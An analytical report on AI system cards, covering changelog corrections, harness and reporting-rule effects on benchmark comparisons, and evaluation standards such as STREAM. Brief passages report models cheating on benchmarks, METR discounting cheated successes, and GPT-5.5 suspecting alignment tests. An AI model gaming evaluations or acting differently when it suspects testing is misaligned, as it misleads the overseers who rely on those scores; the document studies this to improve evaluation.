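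With Mythos 5.2, an important statement about a threshold appeared outside the system card. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, and the question was whether the pace of progress had doubled. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeats of the analysis, the result was 2 or more. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it did not believe the model doubled its overall rate of progress.

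Mowshowitz rightly objects that these figures can't rule out a doubling, though they make one less likely than not. The disagreement is therefore partly over whether Anthropic should need to rule it out. Readers can have this argument only because Anthropic published the interval, since 1.88 alone would have looked safely below 2.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, the day after the release. In it, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The policy applies to acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. The two documents may therefore be consistent, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the decision.

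### What a useful correction contains

Developers also change system cards after publishing them, and the changelogs vary in how much they disclose.

| Card | Correction | Old and new versions given? | Cause given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp scores | Yes | Yes, better detection of cheating |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images | Yes, 70.7% to 70.6% | No |
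| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Effort setting on Vending-Bench | Yes, "max" to "high" | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Description of one figure | No | No, only "a minor error" |
| GPT-6 Astra | Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations | No | Yes, a misconfiguration |

The BrowseComp entry is the best of these. Anthropic gave the old and new scores, the number of suspect answers and how it treated them. It also said that it had rechecked only its best single-agent configuration. This affects a chart in the card that shows how scores change with the amount of computation. Anthropic corrected the highest point on the chart, but the others may still include answers that the improved detector would reject. The correction was only 0.24 percentage points, so the shape of the chart is probably right, though correcting only one point could matter when comparing it with a nearby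 one.

Seventeen days earlier, Anthropic had made the same kind of correction to a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The improved detector found three more cases of cheating, and the score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. The test has 2,500 questions, so three answers are worth 0.12 points, which is consistent with the drop.

OpenAI's changelog entry for HealthBench is less useful. OpenAI revised the scores 19 days after publishing the Astra card and blamed a misconfiguration, but the entry doesn't show the old scores or whether the new ones are higher. Readers would need a copy of the earlier edition to see how much the scores changed.

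OpenAI handled a change to its alignment tests better. When it updated some of them, it added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Earlier, six days after release, it had also explained which alignment tests it built after training. This helps readers because a model can't have trained on a test that didn't exist yet, though it may have trained on similar ones.

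Some corrections concern which model produced a result. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Opus 4.6. In the same edition, it also fixed two model names, updated an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report, and renamed its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the public one. None of these errors seems to have affected a decision about risk.

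A changelog can show changes to commitments as well as to scores. In the first version of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic restated a commitment to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Five days later, it changed this to "all future frontier models" and explained that the new wording matched the commitment as first made. The new wording could exclude a model that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but no longer at the frontier at release. Anthropic printed both versions, so readers can judge whether the change matters.

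Readers also need a way to say which edition they used. The first edition of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, which has no changelog, and the edition with the corrections of 6 March both have "February 2026" on the cover. Two people could accurately cite the February 2026 card for different BrowseComp scores, 83.97% and 83.73%. An edition number or the date of the last change on the cover would prevent this confusion.

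## How far can safety claims be compared across developers?

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a careful system card, a reader can still be unable to tell whose model is more dangerous. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words. They found that companies often run different tests, and that even when two companies run the same test, they may use different versions, tools or settings. This leaves little direct evidence of how their models compare. Two other studies have counted which details are missing.

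### Three reports and one checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades three reports against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed.

Two of the three researchers independently graded the reporting for most tests, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

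For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least in part, and for eight, at least one report met it in full. No report met the other seven. Like the highest score in every domain, these totals are a composite, combining the best example of each criterion from any test in any report. Individual tests were reported much less completely. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

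The three companies also left out different information when they reported results on versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave experts' scores but no labelled intervals. Readers therefore could not compare Google's score with an expert's or judge how precise the other two companies' scores were.

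None of the reports included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The incomplete accounts of elicitation are the most serious problem for comparisons, because a reader who sees two scores can't tell whether one company tried harder to draw out its model's abilities. Missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic used 33 private questions about bioweapons knowledge, and without an example Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning.

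The audit covers only three reports from one spring, and only question-and-answer or task-based tests of chemical and biological risk. It leaves out trials with human participants and open-ended probing by experts. The audit used these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was improving. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting, though the companies had a chance to object.

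### One virology test, two formats

OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the VCT, which tests how well models solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder one, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, so the tie OpenAI reported is not good evidence that o3 was no better at these problems.

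Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But a reader would have needed to know both the format and its likely effect to avoid the wrong conclusion.

Comparisons over time can fail in the same way. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT. The better comparison is with o3's 44%, which shows a gain of eight points. Comparing it with o3's 59% would suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse at virology in a year.

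Even Reed and colleagues had difficulty matching test formats. To show why human scores are useful, they added expert scores to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But the experts took a harder format of the VCT than Gemini did, which makes that part of the comparison too favourable to the model. They disclose the difference in a caption.

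### Missing settings in 102,000 results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied public reporting on a much larger scale. They built a database of about 102,000 results from developers and independent testers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The database identifies each score by details including the benchmark, the part of it the model took and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of the benchmark.

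To measure reproducibility, the researchers checked whether each result was reported with basic settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. For agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, they also checked for the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%.

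This standard is lenient, since a result can meet it without any record of the random seed, the hardware or the exact checkpoint. But the database may make developers look more secretive than they are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6% of them. An empty field could mean that the developer never disclosed the setting, or that the software and volunteers who filled the database missed it in a long document. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described in some detail the harness, time limits and computers it used on one programming test.

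Comparability was harder to measure because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Where at least two reports existed, Reuel and colleagues flagged scores that differed by more than 5%. They flagged 7.2% of the pairs with several reporting parties, but 51.9% (94 of 181) of the groups in which several organisations had reported scores under one metric. The second figure is presumably the better guide because it covers only scores that use the same metric.

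Some of those differences will be due to chance. Repeated runs of the invented lab-protocol test had a standard deviation of 3 points, so two honest testers who each ran it once on the same model would differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their threshold ignores this variation. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain disagreement in half the groups, particularly on large benchmarks, where scores vary less.

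Developers were the only source of scores for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, a lower share than for most other types of benchmark and well below the 15.1% for agentic ones. This offers limited reassurance because the database can contain only published scores, and many of the weapons tests in system cards are private tests that outsiders can't run.

### One model in two harnesses

Leaving out the harness can matter more than leaving out any other setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses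 long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Headlines usually compare the best result in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%. At the same effort setting, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Effort also matters more with the Standard harness, where scores in the table vary by 45 points, than with the Provider Adapter, where they vary by about 3.

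OpenAI announced the model in *GPT‑6 Astra* with the 99.9% figure. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW itself, then mistakenly compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far higher than Sol.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for using its own harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed, though no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Customers can use these features too, so a test without them may understate what the model can do in practice. The higher score is also the relevant one for someone worried about misuse, because an attacker would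 presumably turn the features on.

But a score from a company's best harness is weak evidence of whether its model is better than a rival's. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% would therefore mostly measure the difference between harnesses. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and uses the Standard harness to compare developers.

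Anthropic found a smaller effect when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model solved 57.5% of tasks in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any developer's models, and 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 65.4% in Terminus-2, so its lead was 7.9 or 0.7 points, depending on which GPT-5.2-Codex score is used.

In its summary table, Anthropic used 64.7%, the figure less favourable to itself. This put scores from two harnesses side by side, and the column was headed "GPT-5.2" rather than "GPT-5.2-Codex". Given the number of trials, variation between runs gives the difference a standard error of at most about 2.7 points, so the resulting 0.7-point lead could easily be chance. The other figure would have given a lead of 7.9 points, which is almost three standard errors.

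The next version of the test has produced a wider spread of scores for a single model. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as 88.0%, and puts the model at about 81 to 83% in the harness Anthropic uses for Claude. On Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, while Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 is therefore slightly ahead when each model uses its maker's harness and slightly behind when both use Terminus 2. The margins of error are about 2 points, so neither lead is secure.

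A developer can also change a rival's scores after publishing them. Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) that OpenAI had altered several figures in its launch post. According to TNW's summary, one was the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the mathematics test FrontierMath, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. That is fair, but it means that a lead of a few points in such a table is weak evidence.

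### Two equal models, two reporting rules

Reporting rules can make two models' scores differ even when the test and harness are the same. Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both run the lab-protocol test, and every checkpoint at either company would average 62 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 3. Alder tests ten checkpoints once each and reports the highest score, to be cautious. Birch runs its released model five times and reports the mean.

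| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 62 | 62 |
| Reported figure | Highest of ten checkpoints | Mean of five runs |
| Expected published score | 66.6 | 62 |
| Chance of reaching an alarm threshold of 65 | 82% | About 1% |

If the scores are independent, Alder will publish the higher number about 99% of the time. A journalist who read both system cards would conclude that Alder's model is more dangerous, and a government that applied the same threshold to both would probably ask only Alder for stronger protections.

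The rule can also make the less capable model score higher. If Birch's model averaged 65, it would be the more capable of the two, but Alder's expected score would still be higher, at 66.6. Like Alder, Anthropic reports the highest-scoring snapshot on many of its weapons tests. Outsiders who rank companies by these scores penalise caution and give every company a reason to prefer Birch's rule.

Disclosing the rule only partly solves the problem. A reader who knows that Alder chose the best of ten scores would want to subtract the expected excess, but can't tell how large it is without knowing how closely the checkpoints' scores are correlated. Alder would have to publish all ten scores, or a separate score for its released model, to remove the doubt.

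### Which comparisons hold?

Comparisons are most reliable when a single tester gives both models the same test in the same setup. Otherwise, their reliability depends on what differs between the evaluations and how large the gap in results is.

| Comparison | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (62.7%) and Opus 5 (30.2%) on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Scores from ARC Prize's Standard harness, with a wide gap |
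| Opus 5.5 (87.64%) and Astra (87.27%) on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Yes, as a tie | One outside tester and one harness |
| Opus 4.6 (65.4%) and GPT-5.2-Codex (57.5%) on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | With caveats | One harness, but the maker of one model ran both |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4 on SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens | With caveats | One tester, but Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions |
| Astra (99.9%) and Sol (7.8%) on ARC-AGI-3 | No | Different harnesses |
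| Alder's highest score and Birch's mean | No | Different reporting rules |
| Refusal rates from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests | No | Different requests, graders and safeguards |

The tie comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which ran both models in the same harness, Terminus 2. The test is fair to both models, but it doesn't show which is better. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.12 points, so a lead of 0.37 points is a third of a task.

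SecureBio's results show that refusals complicate comparisons even when one tester runs all the evaluations. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% on the pathogen test and refused almost nothing. Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it answered fewer than one in ten, and those may have been easier or more harmless than the rest. If SecureBio counted refusals as failures, Opus 4's score would fall below 10%, far below GPT-5.5's. The higher score is some evidence of what Opus 4 knows, while the lower one reflects how much it helps someone who simply asks.

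SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful biology requests than the older GPT-5.4. But it had tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on and the checkpoint with them off, so it drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

Comparisons between different setups can still be useful when every known difference works against the conclusion. If Alder's highest score were 55 and Birch's mean were 62 on the same test and harness, a reader could be fairly confident that Birch's model was more capable, because reporting the highest score instead of the mean could only have raised Alder's result. Similarly, in Anthropic's generous comparison, Opus 4.6 scored higher even though GPT-5.2-Codex had the advantage of its maker's harness, and only the small size of the lead keeps the comparison from being convincing.

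Companies' testing practices are also easier to compare than their models' scores, because comparing practices doesn't require a common scale. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out the dangerous-capability tests of eight developers side by side. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests on the released version, prioritised biological risks and ran no evaluations for chemical ones. The main danger is treating an omission from a document as proof that the company didn't do the work.

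### Are system cards meant for comparison?

A developer could reply that this asks too much of a system card. Each company sets its own capability thresholds and uses the card to explain whether a new model has crossed them. For that purpose, the company's own earlier models are often the most useful comparison. Anthropic relied partly on its assessment of Fable 5 when it assessed Opus 5, and a score from OpenAI would not have made that argument much stronger. Requiring everyone to use the same tests could also slow the development of better ones. Campsie and colleagues complain about how little the cards have in common, but they accept that companies often write new tests because the old ones no longer measure what matters.

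This reply works well for some risks. Whether a model might sabotage its own developer's research depends mainly on that model and how the developer uses it. Misuse is different, because a person who wants help with a weapon can choose among all the available models. If Alder's and Birch's models are equally capable but only Alder's reporting rule triggers protections, that person will use Birch's, and Alder's caution will do little to reduce the risk.

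The companies also encourage such comparisons. Anthropic's summary of results for Opus 4.6 has columns for Google's and OpenAI's models, and according to Campsie and colleagues, Anthropic promoted Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. A company that publishes such claims about ability has little basis for objecting when readers try to compare safety in the same way.

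Developers should report the checkpoint, the harness, the number of runs and the aggregation rule even if they don't rank their models' dangers against those of rivals, which they are badly placed to do. Readers need these details not only to compare models but also to check whether a model crossed its developer's own threshold.

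## What do reporting standards ask for?

Several groups have published lists of what a report on an AI test should contain. The most detailed one for tests of dangerous abilities is probably STREAM, the standard Reed and colleagues used in their audit. McCaslin and colleagues, who work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research centre GovAI, published version 1 in 2025. It covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking or AI research. It also covers only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test well enough for readers to see its flaws.

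### How STREAM grades a report

Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to (3 criteria), how the developer built and graded the test (9), elicitation (3), the model's results (3), comparison with people or another baseline (5), and interpretation (5). Some apply only to certain tests. Three apply only if humans grade the answers and three only if a model does, so a multiple-choice test needs neither set. Three of the comparison criteria apply to tests with a human baseline, and the other two apply to tests without one. Most tests therefore have between 19 and 23 applicable criteria, which is why Reed and colleagues scored some tests out of 20 and others out of 23.

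Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report gets 0 if it misses the minimum, 0.5 if it meets the minimum but leaves out important details, and 1 if it also meets all or most of the fuller requirement. The half mark is for honest but incomplete efforts. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information only if it gets full marks on every criterion, and none of the three reports in the audit did.

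Only information in the system card counts. If a benchmark's designers published experts' scores in their own paper, a developer gets credit for those scores only if its system card repeats them. A developer that splits its evidence between several documents can therefore lose marks for facts it has made public. This rule saves readers from searching for the information and makes details less likely to get lost between documents, though it seems harsh.

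The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by one of their colleagues, then merged their versions. They asked for comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a late draft to grade two recent reports, so that McCaslin and colleagues could clarify the wording before publication.

### Three criteria applied to Apex 2.7

McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text about an invented model, Apex 2.7, to show what good reporting looks like. The last column of this table uses their examples, and the middle column applies their rules to a less complete card.

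| Criterion | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | The card reports tests of Apex 2.7-pre only, and says that it had reduced safeguards and differs from the released version | The card also reports tests of Apex 2.7-post, which is identical to the released version, and labels each result |
| Summary statistic | A chart shows the mean score without a number | The text gives the mean (47.3%) and the best run (68.8%), and explains why the best run matters |
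| Uncertainty and runs | The card gives a 95% interval of 42.1 to 52.5% | The card also says that the figures come from ten runs |

A developer that tests only an unreleased version can get full credit for the first criterion if it estimates how that version's ability differs from the released one's. There is no established way to do this, so McCaslin and colleagues accept any reasonable method, including a brief description in words. Anthropic said in a footnote that it expected the helpful-only Mythos 5 to be broadly similar to the final version. That footnote would probably be enough, even though Anthropic never compared the two, because the criterion requires the developer to publish its assumption but doesn't require anyone to check it.

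Reporting standards recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, so a developer that tested only the version without safeguards would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

The Apex example identifies each version by a timestamp, which is more precise than anything in the system cards for Opus 4.6 or Astra. But the dates mix day-first (15/12/2024) and month-first (1/20/2025) formats, so the date of Apex 2.7-pre, 1/11/2024, could mean 1 November or 11 January. An arbitrary serial number would avoid this problem without revealing when the developer saved the checkpoint.

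McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful summary statistics in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, while the maximum usually shows the most worrying output, and one dangerous answer may matter more than the average. The best Apex run answered seven more questions correctly than usual and scored 21.5 points above the mean, which implies a test of 32 questions. That run used a differently worded prompt, so its score could reflect a better prompt, luck or both. Repeating the test with the same prompt would help separate them.

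The uncertainty criterion lets developers choose which measure to report, so readers may not know what an interval covers. The Apex scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points across ten runs, which gives a margin of 5.1 points either side of the mean. This almost exactly matches the published margin, so the published interval covers only variation between runs. Also treating the 32 questions as a sample of those the developer might have asked, as Miller recommends, would widen the interval to roughly 39 to 55%, but either interval would earn full credit.

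Another of the example answers gives the same mean and interval for five runs instead of ten. With the same spread, five runs would give a margin of at least 7 points, so ten is probably the right number and five a mistake.

The grading rule gives half credit to a card that reports an interval without the number of runs, but no credit to one that reports the number of runs without an interval. The second card may be just as informative, because a reader can work out a rough upper limit on the error from the score, the number of questions and the number of runs.

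### Where STREAM misses the checkpoint count

The main text of STREAM asks developers to state which "instances" of a model they evaluated. A complete list would let readers count the checkpoints, but a developer that tested ten and reported results from two could list only those two and reasonably believe it had complied. No separate criterion covers the number of checkpoints tested or the rule for combining scores from different checkpoints.

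In the appendices, the reporting template lets a developer give the result of either the final version or the "highest scoring model version". One item in the detailed checklist asks whether the card includes the highest score, meaning the most worrying one, obtained under any testing condition or variation. Its examples are different elicitation methods, resource limits and versions of the test, and the main text adds different levels of safeguards. The examples don't include checkpoints, although a developer could reasonably count them as variations.

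Telling readers how many scores the highest one beat is more useful than telling them only that it was the highest, because they need that number to allow for luck.

McCaslin and colleagues ask about several kinds of aggregation, but not about how developers combine results across checkpoints. Developers must say whether they used a rule such as best-of-five for the model's attempts. If an automated grader scores each answer several times, they must explain how they combine those scores. In the sample text, the developer takes the median of five. Developers must also explain how much each test contributed to the final conclusion.

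The omission is a little surprising, because McCaslin and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' research on Chatbot Arena and warn that similar selection could become a problem in safety testing. In the summary they had online in January 2026, McCaslin and colleagues mentioned no later version of the standard that might have corrected the omission.

### What other guidance covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* represents the early thinking of an industry group of AI developers. It sorts information by who should see it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is advice for outside testers, based on OpenAI's experience of working with them. Canada's innovation ministry gives more general advice to all evaluators in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

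| | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint count | No separate item | No | No | No |
| Variant | Yes, including how it differs from the released model | Models tested | Model, reasoning setting and safeguards | Version and settings |
| Runs | Yes, for full credit | No | Attempts and retries | No |
| Aggregation rule | For attempts, automated graders and the final decision | How the results were calculated | Only how cheating and similar problems affected the score | How the measure is calculated |
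| Uncertainty | Yes | Statistical power, as a limitation | No | Yes, for almost all tests |

All four standards call for some information about the version tested, but none has a separate item for the number of checkpoints, possibly because most of the advice is meant for testers who receive one model and report on it. Outside testers often can't tell how many other checkpoints the developer tested, so only the developer can supply the count.

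OpenAI gives the most useful advice on harnesses. It separates evaluations meant to show that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold, or that it is better than another model. To show what a model can do, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness and budget. To compare models, it recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget in advance and using the same harness or set of harnesses for each model. The two Astra scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, likewise suit different claims.

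OpenAI says testers should call a result a lower bound if the model's score is still rising at the highest budget. Its example is AISI's simulated cyberattacks, where raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the higher limit.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success when a tester makes repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $20 and independently has a 5% chance of success, a success costs $400 on average. This measure avoids the need to choose k for pass@k, and it's easier to compare $400 with an attacker's likely budget than to interpret a pass@30 of 79%.

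The guidance also covers ways a score can mislead. METR first measured GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes that relied on cheating. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead to its retraining or block its release, and the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, so the good behaviour is weaker evidence than the score suggests.

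OpenAI wrote this list for outside testers, but it could reasonably follow the list in its own system cards too. For example, the list includes the number of attempts, but the Astra card gives no general number of runs for its safety tests.

ISED is stronger on statistics. It asks evaluators to explain how they calculate each measure, including the equation or code, and to give confidence intervals in almost all cases. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval is about 74 to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may not be better.

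ISED's suggestion to check whether intervals overlap works here, but it can mislead on larger tests. If two models scored 830 and 870 out of 1,000, their intervals would overlap slightly, at around 85%. But the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors, and equally good models would differ by that much only about once in 80 comparisons. Publishing an interval for the difference would avoid this problem.

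The Canadian advice is part of a series by members of NAAIMES, a network of public bodies. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (AAIMES Network, 2026) recommends writing down the rule for combining results. It doesn't try to cover agentic tests fully and leaves out attacks on safeguards, though developers rely heavily on both in recent system cards. UK AISI summarises its advice on comparing models as paying attention to how a model produces its outputs, such as its inference settings, and how evaluators analyse them, such as the scoring criteria.

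In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton researchers, argues that evaluators should measure reliability from the start because accuracy alone isn't enough. The coding agent that solved fewer than half as many tasks on all five attempts as on an average attempt illustrates this. In August 2026, NIST (2026) opened another draft evaluation framework, AI 200-2, to comments, specifically inviting them from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

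Other proposals address related problems. McCaslin and colleagues describe Audit Cards, which record the context of an evaluation: the computing power and data available to the evaluators, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. This would help readers judge whether an outside group had enough access, but the description doesn't mention checkpoints or how scores are combined. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard also covers the terms on which outside groups test models.

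Evaluation Cards, the scheme behind the database of 102,000 results, makes scores easier to search and compare, though its basic reproducibility check doesn't cover the exact checkpoint. Its website, run by the EvalEval project, lets anyone report a wrong or missing number and keeps versions of the corrections. That would be useful for system cards too, since two editions of the Opus 4.6 card have the same date on the cover. (Despite its name, *EvalCards* (2025) is a separate proposal.)

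### Clinical trials and the value of deciding first

A clinical trial may measure twenty outcomes, such as blood pressure, pain and days in hospital. If the drug does nothing and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher who reports only that outcome can make a useless drug look effective. If she has to name the main outcome before seeing any results, the chance that it will falsely look significant is 5%. She can still report the other nineteen, but readers will know to trust them less.

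In medicine, researchers can register a trial's plan in advance. The SPIRIT guidelines set out what the plan should contain, and the CONSORT guidelines do the same for the published report. McCaslin and colleagues recommend these guidelines as a starting point for trials in which people attempt biological tasks with and without an AI model. The main lesson, which also applies to automated tests, is that a developer should declare its main outcome measure and every planned analysis before testing starts.

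An AI developer can declare a rule for its results before it has chosen which checkpoint to release. For the lab-protocol test, the developer could say that its main result will be the mean of five runs of whichever checkpoint it releases. It could add that it will treat the model as dangerous if any checkpoint's mean reaches 65. Both scores would then have a clear purpose, and the developer couldn't switch between them after seeing the results.

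Under a similar criterion in STREAM, a model card gets half credit if it explains what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating, and full credit if it also states whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand. A developer can therefore get full credit even if it says it registered nothing. That disclosure is still useful to readers, but a perfect score on STREAM doesn't show that the developer decided anything in advance.

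In the Apex example, the developer sends five conditions to the British and American AI institutes before testing and says that any three would raise the model's risk rating. Some conditions are precise, such as a bypass rate of at least 40% in attacks on the safeguards. Another depends on a "major" increase in the threat level in at least four internal scenarios, which leaves the developer more room to decide afterwards. A developer may also change its interpretation after registration, as long as it says so. Anthropic changed its virus-protocol threshold from 4.5 critical errors to 1.8, which shows why readers need to see both versions.

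The comparison with medicine has limits because developers change their models during testing, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. The staff who tested Claude Opus 4 adapted their search for faults to each snapshot, and a fixed plan would have made that search less effective. Developers should stay free to adapt their tests in this way, and should label the results as exploratory. Fixed rules matter most for the few tests that decide whether a model needs stronger protections.

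### Have reporting standards changed practice?

Reed and colleagues graded reports that came out before STREAM, so their results give a baseline but don't show whether the standard helped. McCaslin and colleagues say that reporting standards have benefited more established fields. They also cite the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced in 2019. Such standards have since spread widely among machine learning conferences. This is good evidence that organisers can get researchers to fill in a checklist, but weaker evidence that the research became easier to reproduce, because a researcher can tick every box and still leave out a setting that matters.

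Grading newer system cards in the same way would show whether reporting has improved since STREAM, but it might have improved anyway. Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reporting was getting better before STREAM. Comparing the biology and hacking sections of the same system cards could help isolate the standard's effect, because STREAM covers biology but not hacking. If developers went from meeting 40% of the criteria to 60% on biology tests, and from 40% to 55% on hacking tests, STREAM might account for about 5 percentage points of the improvement in biology. The true effect could be larger if developers also used STREAM's ideas in their reports on hacking.

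Having a reporting standard doesn't guarantee that reporting will improve. STREAM had existed since the previous year, but Anthropic's general account of how it used snapshots was shorter for Claude Opus 5 than for Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

### The case against disclosing more

Safety teams often work under severe time pressure, and a long checklist could take time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of their criteria need only a few sentences about work the team has already done, and that a three-page template might save time. This is plausible for one test, but a card with ten biology tests could need 140 to 180 answers, since 14 to 18 criteria apply to each test, not counting those on interpretation. Developers can answer many of these once for all the tests, but the checklist is still a burden.

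STREAM also asks developers to report how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases, staff had only hours or days. Readers should know when a team was rushed, because a team without enough time to describe its tests may also have lacked the time to interpret them.

A more serious concern is that a detailed report could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact hazardous parts of an example question. Developers can also give a sensitive detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's attestation in the card instead, without losing marks for the omission.

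The Frontier Model Forum deals with the same concern through three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Models tested, example tasks, how results were calculated, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted experts, agencies and other developers | Detailed threats, in-depth methods, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk | Exploitable weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

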